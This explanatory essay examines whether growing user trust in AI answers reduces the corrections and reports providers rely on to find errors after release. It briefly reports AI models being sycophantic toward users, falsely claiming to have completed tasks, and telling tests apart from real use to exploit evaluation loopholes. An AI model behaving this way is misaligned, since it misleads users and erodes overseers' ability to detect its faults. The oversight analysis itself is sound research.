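# When users stop correcting AI answers: what happens to oversight signals

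## The worry and the terms it uses

Companies that run AI systems keep looking for errors after release, and they learn about some of them from users. People correct a chatbot, press a thumbs-down button, open a source to check a claim, or give up and go elsewhere. The worry is that as more people accept AI answers without question, these signals will become rarer and companies will find fewer of their systems' errors.

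Google now places an AI Overview, a summary that a version of its Gemini model writes from web pages, above the ordinary results of many searches. For the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi put several thousand factual questions to Google and graded the overviews. One error the Times picked out was the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, which the overview gave as 1987. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, the right year was 1986, and the cited pages either conflicted or did not support the claim.

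Suppose a reader thinks the overview has a year wrong and types "wasn't it 1986?" into the follow-up box below it. Google then has a written record of what she thinks the mistake is, though she could be the one who is wrong.

Another reader complains. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that he can press a thumbs-down icon, choose "Report a problem", pick a category and add a few words. The report includes his latest query and its results, so Google's staff have what they need to look into the error. They may not correct that particular summary, though. Search Engine Roundtable's *How Google Search Uses Your Feedback Submission* quotes a comment by Google's John Mueller about search feedback in general. He wrote that the company mostly groups reports together and uses them to improve its ranking systems overall.

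A third reader clicks one of the sources. Google can record the click, but not whether he doubted the date, wanted the opening hours or had some other reason. Given the state of the sources in this case, he might come away with the right year, the wrong one or none, and Google gets no sign of what he concluded unless he returns and searches again.

The last two readers both close the tab. One thought the date looked wrong but did nothing about it, while the other believed it. Both visits look the same to Google as one from someone who got a correct answer to a different question and was happy with it.

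Google advises people who want to double-check an AI Overview to click the links, ask the question in several ways and send feedback if something looks wrong. Largely the same habits protect the reader and give Google information, so when a reader drops them for convenience, she loses that protection and Google loses the information. Google says AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion people. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split the overviews it collected into 98,020 separate claims and found that 11.0% lacked support in the cited pages. About 4% of claims conflicted with those pages, and for another 7% the researchers found nothing on the point in the text they could retrieve.

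### Terms

An *oversight signal* is anything that reaches the provider of an AI system after release and can reveal that an answer was wrong or harmful. The thumbs-down report about the museum is an oversight signal, but the reader's complaint to a friend about the date isn't, because it never reaches Google.

The signal can come from someone other than the person who asked the question. In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that an AI Overview had falsely identified him as a sex offender, after a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert (The Canadian Press, 2025, *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*). The false claims came from articles about another man with the same last name. The people who read the summary acted on it, and MacIsaac objected publicly, first in the press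 and then in a lawsuit. He dropped the suit in July 2026 before any court had tested its claims (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). Google Canada said, in a response carried by CKOM, that when its summaries misinterpret online content, it uses those mistakes to improve the system.

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, an error report or a complaint. The typed "wasn't it 1986?" also counts, even though the user addressed it to the AI and someone at the company would have to find it in the logs. Searching again in different words does not count, because the user has not judged anything.

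That second search is *implicit feedback*, a judgement that the provider infers from behaviour. Other examples are keeping or deleting an AI's edit, clicking a source, and leaving. The inference can be wrong, since someone who rephrases a question may have disliked the answer or may have thought of a better question. A report with the "inaccurate" box ticked is not implicit feedback, because the user has stated the judgement directly.

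*Deference* means accepting an AI answer without checking it, whether or not that is wise. The reader who believed the overview's answer of 1987 and closed the tab deferred. A reader who checked the museum's website before accepting that answer did not defer, even if she ended up with the same belief.

Whether deference is a mistake depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much an error would matter. *Warranted reliance* means accepting an answer unchecked because the expected trouble from an error is less than the trouble of checking. Suppose 9% of answers are wrong, about the rate Oumi found on its test questions, and a check takes thirty seconds and always settles the matter. Checking is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer would cause the user more than 30 ÷ 0.09 seconds, or about five and a half minutes, of trouble. Someone who is idly curious about Bob Marley would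 lose much less than that, so her reliance is warranted, but someone writing a Kingston guidebook would lose much more because she would have to correct a printed page.

If the guidebook author skips the check anyway, that is *complacency*, which means checking less than the system's real error rate and the stakes call for. The cancelled concert would be a more serious example if nobody opened the articles behind the summary before acting on it. The idle reader is not complacent, even though she also skips the check.

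This reckoning includes only the consequences for the user. If the idle reader had checked the date and reported the error, the next thousand people to ask might have got the right year, but that benefit goes to them and to Google, so she has no reason to consider it. Even when a user is sensible to rely on an answer without checking it, the provider learns no more about whether the answer was right than it would from a careless user.

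### Where user signals enter

How a company builds and updates a chat model determines what it can do with these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company starts with a base model pretrained on a large body of data and trains it further on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the company scores the answers with a mix of reward signals (whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it), and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff test the resulting candidate on stored questions, run safety tests and spend time talking to it. A small number of users then get it in an A/B test, which compares versions by thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the results look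 good, the company releases the new version to everyone and staff monitor it.

This cycle repeats often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o alone in about a year, and one of them shows the last step. Users in the A/B test had liked the update, and the company finished rolling it out on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made it clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

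OpenAI also uses user reports to test new models. It took prompts on which users had flagged factual errors, removed identifying details, and ran GPT-5.4 on them. The model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on especially hard conversations that users had flagged. Both tests depend on users flagging bad answers.

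A search summary has more components. Xu and colleagues describe AI Overviews as the joint product of a custom Gemini model, Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a store of facts about people, places and things. Google's systems also decide whether to show an overview for each query. In the researchers' sample of 55,393 trending searches, an overview appeared for 13.7% overall, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. An error may therefore start in the model, in the pages it draws on or in the decision to show a summary, and Google can change any of these. Search Engine Land reported that Google tightened the rules for showing overviews on health queries after complaints about strange overviews in 2024. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google says it uses signals from users (their searches and the feedback they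 send), along with human reviewers, to evaluate and improve its results.

Tests before release catch some errors, but they have become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If tests miss more, more depends on what the provider can find out after release.

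### The argument

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* puts the first half of the worry plainly: people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its costly mistakes, and if it is right often enough they might stop checking altogether. The article is concerned with what this does to users and their work. The argument about oversight carries the thought on to the provider, and it needs four premises:

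1. More people accept AI answers without checking them.
2. People who do so notice and report fewer errors.
3. Providers depend on those reports, and on the traces users leave behind, to find errors.
4. No other channel finds the errors that are then missed.

If all four hold, oversight after release weakens. "Weakens" here means that the provider finds a smaller share of its system's errors, or finds them later. This could happen even if the system made fewer errors every year.

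The first premise covers all deference, whether complacent or warranted. The second involves two steps, because a user has to notice that an answer is wrong and then decide whether to report it. A change in trust could affect either step. The second premise also applies to users who never press a feedback button. If they used to rephrase or click through when an answer looked odd and no longer do, the provider loses their implicit feedback.

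The third premise is about companies rather than users. A provider might collect millions of thumbs-down reports but make little use of them, so losing half would hardly affect it.

The fourth premise matters most, because the conclusion can fail on it alone. The premise is that other channels do not pick up the particular errors that users used to report, which is a narrower claim than that those channels don't work. A provider can pay people to check a random sample of answers, or have a second AI model grade the first one's work. Outsiders can also test the system themselves, and a newspaper's investigation brought the wrong museum date to public notice. The premise could hold for some kinds of error and fail for others. A wrong date is easy to check against a reference, but perhaps only the tenant can recognise bad advice about a quarrel with a landlord.

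No published study appears to follow the whole process from rising trust to an error that a provider failed to find. The existing evidence covers individual steps and comes from research on search behaviour, aviation, programming and chatbots. Strong evidence for one step can still leave the next uncertain.

In the main argument, missing corrections leave the provider with too little information. A further claim is that they can also give it wrong information, which it then uses to train the next model. This claim doesn't follow from the four premises and could be true even if one of them is false. Some training methods compute rewards from how users behave after an answer, and a provider that trains this way may count silence as approval. It would then count the answer given to the reader who believed 1987 and left satisfied as a success, and training would push the model towards more answers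 like it.

### The opposing thought

People may also correct AI less because there is less to correct. Oumi graded the overviews twice on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI built for testing models. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026. The error rate fell by two fifths, from 15% to 9%, so complaints could have fallen by as much without any reader becoming less careful. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, compared the two versions on the same 158 queries, those for which Oumi had usable results from both, and the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. Google disputes the study, saying the benchmark is flawed and doesn't reflect what people search for. That objection casts more doubt on how high the error rate is than on whether it fell, and OpenAI's results on flagged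 conversations also suggest a decline.

On this view, users reasonably defer more as a tool improves. In the example above of a thirty-second check, a user facing October's error rate should have checked any answer that could cause her more than 200 seconds of trouble if wrong. By February that threshold had risen to 333 seconds, so she could reasonably trust the answers that fell between the two. The provider would receive fewer complaints from her, mostly because the tool was making fewer errors.

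In the same comparison, the answers became more accurate but less well sourced. Webb found that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported by their cited pages fell from 52% to 38%. Readers who still opened the links were therefore less likely to find the whole answer confirmed there.

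## From an error to a report: why fewer complaints can mean two things

Complaints can fall because answers improve or because users miss more errors. A simple formula shows why we can't tell which from the number of complaints alone.

The number of reports to expect is:

expected reports = N × e × d × r

N is the number of answers in some period, such as a month. The error rate e is the share of those answers that are wrong, and it depends on the system and on what people ask it. The noticing rate d is the share of wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong, which depends on what she already knows and whether she checks. The reporting rate r is the share of noticed errors that she signals to the provider in any form, which depends on how much trouble reporting is and whether she thinks it worthwhile. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that users of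 a coding assistant inside Google rated only 0.6% of turns, which the researchers attributed to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work.

Suppose a provider gives one million answers in a month and 10% of them are wrong, which makes 100,000 wrong answers. If users recognise 20% of these, they notice 20,000 errors. If they report 5% of what they notice, the provider gets 1,000 reports. The objection rate q, which is d times r, is then 1%, so one wrong answer in a hundred draws an objection. (These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic, not measurements.)

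Suppose the provider releases a better model and e halves, or the model stays the same and d halves because users pay less attention.

| | Wrong answers | Errors noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate halves | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Noticing rate halves | 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

The provider gets 500 reports either way, but its system gives 50,000 wrong answers a month in one case and 100,000 in the other. Reports would also fall to 500 if r halved, for instance because the provider moved the thumbs-down button into a menu. Users would still notice 20,000 errors and could protect themselves, so only the provider would be worse off.

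Deference affects d, the noticing rate. Suppose users immediately spot 10,000 of the 100,000 wrong answers because they know the subject. They check another 20,000 against some other source and find the error in half of them, which brings the total noticed to 20,000. If everyone stopped checking, users would notice only the first 10,000, and d would halve.

Both changes can happen together, since people tend to notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If e and d both halve, reports fall to 250. A provider that assumed errors had fallen as much as reports would think it had removed three quarters of its errors when it had removed half.

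Some complaints are also mistaken. As Nam and colleagues point out, a correct answer may frustrate a user who doesn't understand it. If the false objection rate f is 0.1%, the 900,000 correct answers in the example draw 900 complaints, and the provider starts with 1,900 in total. Halving the error rate reduces the total to 1,450, while halving the noticing rate reduces it to 1,400. A provider could investigate every complaint and discard the mistaken ones, but it would again be left with 500 in both cases.

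### Too many unknowns

More detailed feedback doesn't remove the difficulty. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, consider a provider that sorts conversations by topic and knows, for each topic, how many answers users rated and how many of those ratings were thumbs-up. From these two numbers, the provider can't determine the three it doesn't know: the share of answers that were good, how often satisfied users leave a rating, and how often dissatisfied users do.

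If 1,000 answers about cooking draw 20 thumbs-down and 9 thumbs-up, there could be 100 bad answers, with users rating 20% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones. There could also be 500 bad answers, with users rating 4% of the bad answers and 1.8% of the good ones.

The two researchers tested several statistical corrections on a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They hid the scores and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when dissatisfied. About 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Corrections that used no outside information about response rates missed the true share of good answers by 22 to 33 percentage points, some too low and one too high. Another correction, which started from assumptions about how often satisfied users leave ratings and how much more often dissatisfied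 ones do, gave an estimate of 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%.

I would not put much weight on that success, because the correction's assumptions closely fitted the simulation. The correction assumed a typical rating rate of 7% for satisfied users, and the simulation drew that rate from a range of 2% to 12%, whose midpoint is 7%. A feedback dashboard shows how many thumbs-down arrive for each thumbs-up, which depends on both how good the answers are and who rates them. Operators therefore need another source, such as an audit, to learn facts like the rating rate, although Morandi and Viswanathan think they can read them off any feedback dashboard.

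Cities have the same problem with reports of fallen trees. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few fallen trees, or residents who seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that counting the reported incidents cannot separate the two explanations, so they use duplicate reports instead. Once the first report establishes that a tree is down, the number of further reports about it shows how readily people there report. This works because many people walk past the same tree. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so nobody else can report the same error, though the method might suit a search summary that thousands of people see.

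Medicine has a longer record of counts changing because reporting changed. Reports of side effects in the European Medicines Agency's database have risen, and according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the rise seems to come mainly from members of the public reporting non-serious reactions after a change in the law. A related study, *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, lists other factors that can affect the number of reports, including media attention and how new the drug is, and concludes that nobody can work out how much each contributes.

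A surge of complaints about an AI product can be as hard to interpret as a drop. In October 2025 OpenAI looked into complaints that Codex, its coding agent, had got worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, the Codex team reported finding no conclusive large fault (Tibo, 2025). They blamed a mixture of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

### Large providers and small ones

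A provider needs much less information to learn that a particular fault exists than to work out what a change in the number of reports means. A large provider may get enough reports to learn of a fault even if hardly anyone objects.

In a system that gives a billion answers a day, a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 answers produces 10,000 bad answers a day. That volume is realistic, since *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. If users object to 0.1% of the bad answers, the provider gets 10 reports a day, and the first should arrive within a few hours. If users became half as likely to notice the fault, the provider would still get five reports a day.

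A provider with a million answers a day and the same rates has 10 bad answers a day and can expect one report every 100 days. The chance of a month with no reports is about 74%. If one in 100 million of the large provider's answers contains a dangerous instruction, 10 people a day receive one, and that provider can also expect to wait 100 days for a report.

At an objection rate of 0.1%, one report arrives for every 1,000 people who get the bad answer, whatever the size of the provider. If people notice the error half as often, one report arrives for every 2,000. Having that many people get a bad answer for each report may be tolerable when the fault is a broken link, but not when the answer could put someone in hospital.

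The ten reports also have to stand out. If users mistakenly complain about 0.01% of correct answers, a system that gives a billion answers a day gets about 100,000 mistaken complaints daily, and chance alone will change that total by a few hundred from one day to the next. Ten extra complaints won't show up in the total, so a person or program has to read them and identify that they describe the same thing.

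In March 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The cause was three changes, made between early March and mid-April, that affected different users at different times. One introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the tool all missed it. Anthropic credits the fixes to people who sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Some of that credit may be politeness, since the update was an apology to customers, but the company had little reason to exaggerate how much its own tests had missed.

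Something similar had happened in August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also describes problems that at first looked like normal variation. Willison's blog post about the incident, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed what users were reporting. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not sent in as feedback. A user who sends in a bad conversation therefore points to the failure and makes it easier for engineers to examine.

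### Which errors go unreported

The formula uses one noticing rate for all errors, but some are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 wrong answers are blatant, and users notice 80% of them. The other 80,000 look right, and users notice 5%. Users then notice 16,000 blatant errors and 4,000 plausible ones, or 20,000 in all, as before. If they report 5% of the errors they notice of each kind, the provider gets 800 reports of blatant errors and 200 of plausible ones, so blatant errors make up 80% of the reports but only 20% of the errors.

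If the provider then fixes every blatant error, reports fall by 80%, from 1,000 to 200. Wrong answers fall by only 20%, to 80,000, and users are likely to believe the ones that remain. Users haven't become less careful, but the drop in complaints makes the improvement look four times as large as it is.

Errors that look right are common in real conversations. Potts and Sudhof used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. One of the three most frequent types was the "confidence trap", in which the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The labelling model probably missed some of these, since it may overlook the same errors that users do.

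The people who report errors also differ from those who don't. Among the ten most common subjects in those conversations, software development had the strongest association with open objections. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can spot mistakes and are inclined to point them out, which would raise both d and r. A provider that relied on complaints would then learn a lot about bad code and less about bad advice to people who asked because they didn't know the subject.

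The same thing happens with New York's 311 line, which takes non-emergency requests and complaints. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared complaints about heating and hot water from buildings in similar physical condition. The neighbourhoods that complained less than expected had more unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English. Liu and colleagues found that people in downtown Manhattan reported problems with street trees at three times the rate of people in Queens, even for similar incidents. If the city sent help based only on the number of complaints, it would neglect the neighbourhoods that report less. An AI company that fixes whatever its users complain about most could make the same mistake.

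### Leaving without complaining

Some users notice the error and are annoyed, but leave without reporting it. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between customers who respond to poor quality by leaving (exit) and those who complain (voice). In his dictionary entry *Exit and Voice* (2018), he calls exit powerful but blunt. Managers can see that customers are leaving, but those customers aren't leaving to improve the firm and give it little information about what is wrong.

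It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot user has even given up on it. The most common failure that Potts and Sudhof found is the "walkaway", in which the user leaves the conversation without comment, with her problem apparently unsolved. But a user who got what she needed also stops typing. Over a longer period, the provider can see who comes back. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of developers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four, and found that those who had sounded unhappier were somewhat less likely to return. The correlation was only 0.15, so the provider can infer little from a developer's absence about whether the assistant had let him down, and nothing about which answer did.

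Whether people choose exit or voice depends partly on the market. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, show that competition could in theory raise or lower complaints, though their data on local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman. If chatbots are like airlines in this respect, a user with a rival's app on her phone may try the question there instead of explaining what went wrong. The reporting rate would then fall as competition grew, even if people trusted AI no more than before.

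When users leave, the mix of those who remain also changes. If the people who catch errors are the ones who get fed up and leave, the remaining users will notice a smaller share of errors on average. The provider would then receive fewer complaints per answer, even though no user had become more trusting.

### A recipe, a dose and a battle

How much deference matters depends on how users discover an error. Suppose a chatbot's bread recipe calls for a tablespoon of salt where it should be a teaspoon. The baker may trust the recipe completely, but she will still taste the bread, so the noticing rate is high and more trust would hardly lower it. The problem is the reporting rate, because she will have closed the conversation hours before she tastes the bread, and she may blame her own measuring or go back to her cookbook. If enough people bake the bread, though, a few will probably complain,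 and the complaint ("far too salty") is easy to act on.

Suppose the chatbot tells parents to give a child twice the right dose of a liquid painkiller. The label on the bottle gives the right dose, but a parent has to read it to notice the mistake. If 1,000 parents get this answer, half of them read the label and spot the mistake, and 5% of those report it, the company gets 25 reports. If parents come to trust the chatbot more and only a quarter read the label, the company gets 12 or 13, which is still enough to find the fault if someone is looking. But 250 more children may get a double dose. If only 40 parents had asked, the same drop in label reading would cut the expected number of reports from one to a half, and the company could easily get none.

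People may be more likely to report the mistake once a child becomes ill. Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers reported hazardous incidents at substantially higher rates than other incidents. But even very serious harm can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, the figure was 71.6%, so reporting depends heavily on the setting. An AI company is worse placed to learn of harm than either monitoring system, because a parent may attribute the symptoms to the original illness, and a doctor who recognises an overdose may not know that a chatbot suggested the dose.

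Finally, suppose a student asks about a minor medieval battle and the chatbot invents a letter from one of the commanders. She knows nothing about the battle, and nothing in the conversation contradicts the claim. Here d is zero, so the expected number of reports is also zero, however many students get the same answer. More trust can't lower that number. A historian who later reads the student's essay might recognise the letter as an invention, but would probably correct the student rather than report the error to the company.

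## How often users object now

The examples above used round numbers for how often users notice and report errors. Few measured rates are available because the companies that hold the conversations publish little about them, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 have counted objections in some form.

Nam and colleagues counted how often Google's programmers pressed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in Cider Chat, the assistant in the company's internal code editor. They randomly sampled 372 people who had made more than ten requests between March 10 and May 11, 2025. Over those nine weeks, the 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 of the assistant's answers (the 0.6% mentioned earlier), or roughly one for every two developers, and only 2% of the conversations contained a rating.

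Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* that ordinary users may not want the burden of rating a chatbot's answers. According to *Constraining Participation* (2024), which draws on a survey of ChatGPT users who had sent feedback, ChatGPT's interface encourages simple, one-way comments from individuals and doesn't let them change their feedback later. For example, someone who gives a bread recipe a thumbs-up before tasting the bread may have no way to take it back.

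### Objections typed into the chat

People also object in their next message. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a chat in which a student asked for the mean of some scores. ChatGPT gave it as 11, and the student typed "isnt it 12.167?" ChatGPT apologised and agreed, and the student went on to the next question. A count of button presses would miss this objection, although it points out the error and gives the right answer.

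In a survey for *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they usually make corrections in a chat by sending a follow-up message, and 5.9% said they make none. The percentages are all multiples of 1/17, so the group may have been as small as 17. The question was about how people make corrections, including to their own earlier messages, not how often they object to an answer.

Nam and colleagues looked for such reactions in bulk by treating each message after the first as a response to the answer before it. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Programmers often paste error messages into the chat, and the model repeatedly misclassified these as annoyance. So for every message labelled negative, the researchers used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the error text,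 and had the model rate only those words.

The method classified about 7% of all turns as negative, 1% as positive and 75% as neutral. The other 17% were opening messages, which had no answer to react to. The method found a reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did.

The researchers checked the model's labels against the developers' button ratings. On 32 turns, a developer had both rated the answer and written a message with a clear tone, and the rating and the tone tended to agree. The developers rated about 200 answers, so most ratings came without such a message, and the two kinds of feedback mostly cover different answers. Two of the researchers also labeled 50 messages from each category themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases overall and 85% in the negative category.

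The 8% may well be too low, because people can correct an AI without sounding annoyed. The model's instructions defined neutral text as factual and free of emotion, and "isnt it 12.167?" would probably have counted as neutral. Neutral messages are so common that if one in ten contained a complaint, the share of turns with a complaint would double.

Tone also shows whether the developer was satisfied, not whether the code was right. The two readers were instructed to judge satisfaction because judging correctness would have required fully understanding each task. A developer who thanked the assistant for subtly faulty code would therefore count as satisfied. Ratings have the same weakness. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that Claude users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

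The formula's objection rate is the share of wrong answers that users object to, so neither the 0.6% nor the 7% measures it. Suppose 10% of Cider Chat's answers were wrong. Even if every rating was a thumbs-down on a wrong answer, users would have flagged only 6% of the errors with the buttons. Their negative messages could have flagged up to 70%, or far fewer if developers were mostly annoyed about other things.

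Similar methods can also give very different results. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, and even technical help, among the lowest-rated topics, had about two good interactions for each bad one. At Google, by contrast, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by seven to one.

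Google's programmers may be harder to please, but the two teams may also have drawn the line between neutral and positive in different places. People find this line hard to draw. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, the two readers in the Google study scored 0.72. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the people who labelled conversations to check the ChatGPT classifiers scored only 0.13 on interaction quality, and that the check used just 149 conversations.

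### Failures that nobody mentions

Potts and Sudhof started with AI failures and asked how many drew a reaction from users. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million. WildChat's users let researchers publish what they wrote in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The sample excluded immediate refusals and conversations tagged as explicit or adversarial.

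By their count, 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations (63%) contained a failure. Of these, 79% were invisible failures, in which the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong, and 12% were visible. In the other 9%, which were mixed, the user reacted to some problems and missed others. A reaction could be a correction, a show of frustration, a pointed request for clarification or a repeat of the same request, so 12% is low even under a broad definition.

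Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that relied on overt signs would catch just 12% of failures. That figure seems to undercount the overt signs users give slightly, since the mixed conversations contain them too. Such a system could flag 21% of the failed conversations, though it would miss some of what went wrong in them.

AI models did the labelling in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 went through each conversation and tagged its turns with any of 63 signals. Fifty of these concerned the AI, such as a factual error or a missed intention, and 13 concerned the user, such as correcting the AI or repeating a request.
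2. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, which showed where the three models had agreed and where they had not. From this report alone, without seeing the conversation, it decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted.

The researchers chose this procedure because it increased agreement between models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of labels (kappa = 0.62) when they judged failures directly from the transcripts, and on 94% (kappa = 0.84) when they judged from the reports.

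Two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. The models agreed less when they tagged the conversations themselves, with a kappa of 0.70 on whether the user had corrected the AI and only 0.49 on whether the AI had made a factual error. The labels are therefore more reliable on whether a user objected than on whether the user had reason to, and identifying an invisible failure requires both judgments. "Failure" also covers much more than wrong answers, since it includes a competent response to a question the user didn't mean to ask.

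#### Conversations with one message

In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. These conversations end with the AI's answer, so their logs can't contain an objection to it. When single-message conversations are excluded, the share of failures that were invisible falls from 79% to 50%.

By Potts and Sudhof's own numbers, most invisible failures come from conversations in which the user wrote once and never replied, although they say otherwise. The whole sample had 13,189 visible or mixed failures. If half of the failures in longer conversations were invisible, those conversations contain at most about 13,000 invisible failures. The remaining 36,000 or so, nearly three quarters of all invisible failures, must then come from single-message conversations.

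The 79% is still the relevant figure for a provider that looks for complaints in its logs, because people who leave after one message don't leave a complaint there. It is a poor measure of how trusting people are, since many who said nothing may have noticed that the answer was bad. The 50% probably errs in the other direction. People often write a second message because the first answer didn't work, so conversations that continue are likely to include a disproportionate number of people with complaints.

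A user who leaves after a bad answer may also have objected in some other way. In the *Mutable Transcripts* survey, 23.5% of participants said they sometimes make corrections by restarting the conversation, which would make the original look abandoned. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which also uses WildChat, notes that some users stop using the assistant or take the task elsewhere and disappear from the log. Users who receive "fabricated compliance", where the chatbot falsely claims to have done what they asked, have more reason to come back. The log may therefore overrepresent users whom the chatbot misled.

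Pang and colleagues used logs from Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and treated a user leaving the conversation as a sign that the last answer was probably poor. They called this a coarse proxy, and it probably suits a social chatbot better than one that people ask for facts.

WildChat also seems to have unusually short conversations. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had requested them under European data protection law. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in a larger version of WildChat. The 300 were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each, but equally heavy WildChat users averaged only 2.6 turns.

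The donated conversations also lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.4 hours for the heavy WildChat users. A few very long conversations must raise that average, but some people clearly return to an old conversation after they've had time to try the answer, as the baker with the salty loaf could. At Google, where the assistant is part of people's daily work, only about a third of conversations had a single message.

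#### Newer models, but no newer users

The models behind WildChat are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of its single-message prompts: Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. They labelled the new answers as before. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible.

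The people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers from the rerun, so they had no chance to object. The rerun is good evidence that the error rate has fallen, but it doesn't show whether today's users notice or report errors.

It also gives some reason to doubt that the labels are stable. If single-message conversations in the main sample had failed at the same 41.7% rate, 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail for the overall rate to reach 63%. Opus 4.6 was the labeller as well as one of the four models, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

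If the improvement is anywhere near as large as it looks, though, it would on its own cut objections by more than three quarters.

### Noticing and reporting, measured separately

A log shows only the objections that users made, so researchers have to ask users which errors they noticed but didn't mention. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people read AI responses, many of which contained an error, and could write follow-up requests. The researchers recorded whether a request named the error. At the end of the study, participants said which errors they had noticed or suspected. The table covers 360 erroneous responses.

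| What the participant said afterwards | Responses | Agreed with the faulty paragraph | Named the error in a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed it | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| Suspected something | 84 | 90% | 1% |
| Didn't notice | 114 | 92% | 4% |

The noticing rate was 45% and the reporting rate was 72%. The objection rate, the share of faulty responses in which participants named the error, was about 34%. People who only suspected an error behaved almost exactly like those who had noticed nothing. They agreed with the faulty paragraph nine times out of ten and hardly ever mentioned the problem, so a provider would learn almost nothing from their doubts.

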